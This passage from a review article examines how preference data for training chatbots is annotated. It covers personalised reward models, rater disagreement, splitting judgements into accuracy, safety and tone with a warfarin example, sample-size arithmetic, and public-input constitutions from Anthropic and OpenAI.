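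On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy on new comparisons to 67 per cent, from 64 per cent for an existing reward model. Removing the individual part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, even for people who had supplied at least 250 comparisons. In both datasets, scores fitted to one rater predicted that person's choices no better than scores fitted to somebody else. For people new to the model, learning from five of their comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

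Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find individual preferences at all by altering PRISM's data so that two groups of raters wanted opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal strong, simple differences, though perhaps not weaker or more complicated ones.

This doesn't show that people want the same things from a chatbot. Many raters' preferences may have been too unstable to predict, and most of Community Alignment's shared prompts weren't about politics or other divisive subjects. The representation of the responses came from a reward model already trained on pooled preferences, so it may have lost some of the distinctions people disagree about.

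The study also casts doubt on earlier evidence for personalisation. LoRe, a 2025 method with separate weights for each person, had achieved about 98 per cent accuracy on new comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code stored preferred responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. With the fault corrected, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model it had started from.

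### Which raters are hard to predict?

Methods that predict individual raters also work less well for people with unusual views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on 46 datasets of ratings on subjects such as hate speech and politeness. Prediction errors were larger for people whose ratings differed more often from others' ratings of the same texts. The average squared error rose by 2.5 per cent of the squared range of the scale for every standard deviation of extra disagreement, which is an increase of 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who gave more ratings were not significantly easier to predict.

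The alternative methods are worst at predicting the ratings of people whose views a majority vote would discard. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to serve minorities by collecting individual ratings, although these datasets contain ratings of short texts rather than choices between chatbot answers.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should concentrate on guidelines that increase agreement. That is reasonable advice for a developer who wants everyone to apply one standard, but if the goal is to predict individual views, such guidelines could improve accuracy by removing the differences the model was meant to learn. The study didn't test the advice, because it compared people within existing datasets and didn't give any of them new guidelines.

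## How should a researcher choose between the two, or combine them?

Published advice on choosing between the subjective and objective paradigms mostly concerns what the data is for, whether anyone can check the answer, who is entitled to set the standard, and whether the final dataset should preserve disagreement. Researchers need to settle all four before writing instructions, because the answers determine which annotators to recruit and how many.

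### Four decisions

Díaz and colleagues advise designers to choose whose perspectives to include based on the dataset's purpose, not on convenience or cost. One way to identify the purpose is to ask whether the designers would report an even split between two answers as a finding or fix their instructions. They need to know this before they collect any data.

The choice of raters depends partly on whether anyone can check the answer. Questions of fact need raters with relevant knowledge, and questions about a community's beliefs need a sample of that community. On some other questions, reasonable people keep disagreeing, and neither facts nor shared customs settle them. Coyne thinks the designers or a representative public could decide these, but that it makes no sense to treat raters' answers as evidence when there is nothing for them to be evidence of.

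A question can also have a factual answer but still require a judgment about whether to give it. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He would let a representative group decide, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The drawback is that if most of the group wanted a refusal, the chatbot would withhold a true answer.

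Coyne offers three considerations for deciding who sets the standard. Companies have an interest in how their products talk, which is a reason to leave style to the designers. Designers who set the standard also remain clearly responsible for the results. Legitimacy is a reason to let the public set it, at least for decisions that affect many people. Coyne doesn't rank these considerations, so a company whose chatbot advises people on benefit claims could cite responsibility as a reason to keep control or legitimacy as a reason to hand it to the public.

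In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state whether disagreement is the signal they want to study or noise they want to remove. Researchers who want to remove it still need to know its cause. Harvey and colleagues report that some managers respond to widespread disagreement by rejecting annotators' work and refusing to pay them, which is unfair and does not fix unclear instructions. Adding a "cannot tell" option helps researchers find the items that nobody could judge.

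### Splitting a task into dimensions

These decisions can differ between qualities of the same answer. Coyne therefore proposes annotating each quality separately, with its own raters, instructions, checks and method of combining the results. Even "helpfulness" mixes correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. He cites some evidence that rating each aspect separately works better than giving an overall rating, but acknowledges that running several pipelines takes more computing power.

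Splitting the task into dimensions leaves open how much each one should count. Coyne replies that a single overall score also weights the dimensions, but implicitly, and that developers can ask whether the weights, too, should be decided by designers, evidence or a representative public. This is a fair defence of splitting, but it doesn't specify which weights to use.

A more practical objection is that raters may be unable to rate the dimensions separately. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, marked irrelevant texts down for accuracy too. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In measurement theory, it is a failure of discriminant validity, which Harvey and colleagues describe as whether labels track things they aren't supposed to measure. If raters can't separate the dimensions, a dataset with separate columns for accuracy and tone would look more precise than it is.

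Using different raters for each dimension, as Coyne suggests, solves part of the problem, because one rater's annoyance at a cold answer can't affect another rater's accuracy score. But each rater still reads the whole answer, and an expert may trust a well-phrased one more. A researcher could test this by having an editor write a curt and a warm version of each answer with the same facts, then showing the versions to different experts. If the warm versions score higher for accuracy, the experts aren't judging accuracy alone. A correlation between accuracy and tone ratings wouldn't prove this, since people who write accurate answers may also write pleasant ones.

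### A dataset of answers to medical questions

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. A user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. One answer curtly warns her that ibuprofen raises her risk of bleeding and advises her to ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. The other is very sympathetic but says a couple of tablets won't do any harm. A rater asked only to pick the better answer might well choose the sympathetic one.

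The developer could instead ask three groups of people three questions. The wording below is invented for this example.

| Quality | Who answers | Question on the screen | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Three pharmacists or doctors, with guidelines | "Mark every statement that is false according to the prescribing reference provided. Judge only what the text states. If the reference does not settle a statement, mark it 'cannot tell'." | Discuss the evidence, then correct the label or the guidelines |
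| Dangerous advice | Three trained raters, with the developer's policy | "Which of rules 1 to 3 does this answer break, if any? Apply the rules as written, even if you would have chosen different ones." | Clarify the rules and rate again |
| Tone | About 100 people who resemble the expected users | "Imagine you had asked this question. Which answer speaks to you in the way you would prefer? Give your own view. We expect people to disagree." | Keep the share who chose each answer |

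The instruction to judge only what the text states guards against experts reading their own knowledge into it. Díaz and colleagues cite research by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty in which medical experts were more likely than other people to report, wrongly, that a text expressed a medical relationship, because they already knew the relationship was real. A pharmacist who knows about warfarin could similarly see a warning in a vague answer that doesn't contain one.

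The policy on dangerous advice might have three rules. An answer breaks rule 1 if it recommends more than the maximum dose in the reference, rule 2 if it recommends a combination that the reference lists as unsafe, and rule 3 if it fails to direct a user with listed emergency symptoms to urgent care. Experts can estimate how often taking warfarin with ibuprofen causes bleeding, but someone still has to choose how much risk the chatbot may take. The developer is responsible for the chatbot, so it has a good reason to make that choice itself, ideally after consulting doctors and patients.

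Coyne would let the developer choose the tone too, since there is no factually correct tone and the company has an interest in its own style. But he accepts that raters may know things about customers that designers don't. A developer who wants frightened patients to keep reading, for example, has a practical reason to ask people like them about tone.

Tone raters should see only answers that have already passed the accuracy and safety checks, and the two answers they compare should give the same medical advice. Otherwise some raters will choose the answer whose advice they like. For the warfarin question, the raters would compare the curt warning with a sympathetic one, and would never see the claim that ibuprofen is harmless.

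This order also deals with the problem of weights, because an answer that breaks a rule is excluded however warm it is. The solution is crude, since even an answer that gets the colour of a tablet wrong would fail the accuracy check. The guidelines would have to specify which errors are serious enough to exclude an answer.

### How many raters does a subjective question need?

The hundred tone raters in the example come from the standard formula for estimating a share of a population:

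$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters per item, $p$ is the share who would choose one answer, $E$ is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. If opinion is evenly split, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, its highest possible value. Estimating the split to within 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 raters. Estimating it to within 5 points requires about 385, because halving the margin requires four times as many people. A less even split needs fewer raters. For example, a 90–10 split needs about 35 for a 10-point margin.

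Most preference datasets fall far short of these numbers. HelpSteer2-Preference had three to five raters per pair. Community Alignment was built for comparing people, but guaranteed only ten raters for each shared prompt, which gives a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. If the public is evenly divided over two answers and a researcher asks five people, at least four of them will agree 37.5 per cent of the time, which could look like a clear preference. If the public is split 60–40, most of a panel of five will prefer the less popular answer about 32 per cent of the time.

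The formula assumes a random sample of the people whose views matter. With 385 volunteers from one website, a researcher can estimate the views of that website's users precisely and still be wrong about patients. Comparing groups requires even more people. With 96 older and 96 younger raters, the margin of error is 10 points for each group but about 14 points for the difference between them.

A thousand pairs with 96 raters each would require 96,000 judgements. Researchers need that many only if they want to know how opinion splits on every pair. To learn how often people prefer the warmer version overall, they could spread a few thousand judgements across all the pairs, although many judgements from one person are less informative than the same number from different people. They could also collect 96 judgements on each of 50 well-chosen pairs, 4,800 in all, and use small panels for the rest.

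### Recording which guideline a rater applied

Objective data needs fewer raters per item, but researchers still have to find out whether raters used the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes that raters mark which criteria apply to an item without seeing the final labels. The designers then convert the marked criteria into labels.

In a small trial, four people annotated 200 sentences using 12 criteria for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair labelled each sentence subjective or objective in the usual way, and the other pair only marked criteria.

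| | Usual method | Marking criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels, first and second batch (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Agreement on criteria, first and second batch | not recorded | 0.29, 0.39 |
| Average time for 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

Only two people used each method, so the differences between the columns could come from the people rather than the methods. The gap between agreement on labels and agreement on criteria is more informative because the same pair produced both. Most of their disagreements about criteria still led to the same label, so measuring only label agreement would have missed them. The pair using the usual method said they came to rely more on their own judgement and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

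Recording criteria takes more than twice as long, but the data remains useful when a policy changes. If the medical developer dropped rule 2, it could recalculate which answers are acceptable without hiring annotators again.

Hiding the labels is meant to stop raters from choosing a verdict and then finding a criterion to fit it. It may also make the results stricter, as hiding the rule did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments. The raters in the medical example know they are looking for breaches, which probably avoids this extra strictness but lets them start from the verdict.

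### Standards written from public input

Developers can also combine the paradigms in sequence, first asking the public for its views and then turning the results into a standard for everyone. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how 1,002 American adults voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed their own. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the team excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The invitation was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

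Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had written 21 opening statements because people in pilots without examples had been confused. Seven of the 21 came directly from principles in Anthropic's constitution. The researchers also removed duplicates, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement, such as one requiring the AI to report crimes, leaving 275 statements. Huang and colleagues think the opening statements made little difference among so many, since mainly the earliest voters would have seen them.

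To choose the final rules, the team used software to sort participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated probabilities of agreement in each group $g$:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72, which just misses the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. Scoring statements this way keeps a small group from being outvoted, but it also removes the rules on which the groups disagree most. A model trained on the remaining rules gets no direct instruction from the public on those subjects.

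The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. The public supplied most of the content, while the researchers decided what counted as a usable rule and how many to keep.

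OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the company's Model Spec. Without reading the Spec, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts by their own preferences and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

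The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The company also chose prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations.

OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was sensible not to follow the rankings automatically, because the reviewers considered risks that people ranking single answers had no reason to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. But nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence and OpenAI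 kept the authority, although the company says that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) have since released an OpenAI dataset that pairs contested prompts with rubrics from the public, so that others can examine why people preferred a response. Scores based on the rubrics predicted held-out human rankings. The dataset makes it easier to check how a company interprets public input, but it doesn't give the public a vote on what the company does with that input.

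### What to publish

Other researchers can judge these choices only if they can see them. Díaz and colleagues ask dataset creators to publish the precise instructions and explain how they chose the wording. Because screen layout can change answers, screenshots are better than a transcript. Creators should also include every example that raters saw, with the date of each revision. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of language datasets labelled for negation, which found that a third had no guidelines and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones.

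Readers also need to know how the team found and screened raters, whom it removed and why, what it paid, and how many judgements each person supplied. In the medical example, "three pharmacists" could mean that three people from a pool of 60 rated each answer, or that the same three rated every answer.

Releasing each person's ratings, including ties and "cannot tell" answers, lets others calculate agreement and try different ways of combining the ratings. The developer can also release a majority label. But individual data carries a privacy risk, because a few details such as age, region and occupation may identify someone. Díaz and colleagues advise extra care with such details, so a developer could publish broad age bands or limit access to the full file. They also point out that labels can go out of date when medical standards change, so the developer should name the edition of the prescribing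 reference.

The dataset should also mark repeated items and record the time between the two ratings. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics mention measuring whether raters agree with themselves. If the 100 tone raters each judged five pairs again a week later, the developer could use the 500 repeated judgements to see how much of the disagreement about tone lasts longer than a week.
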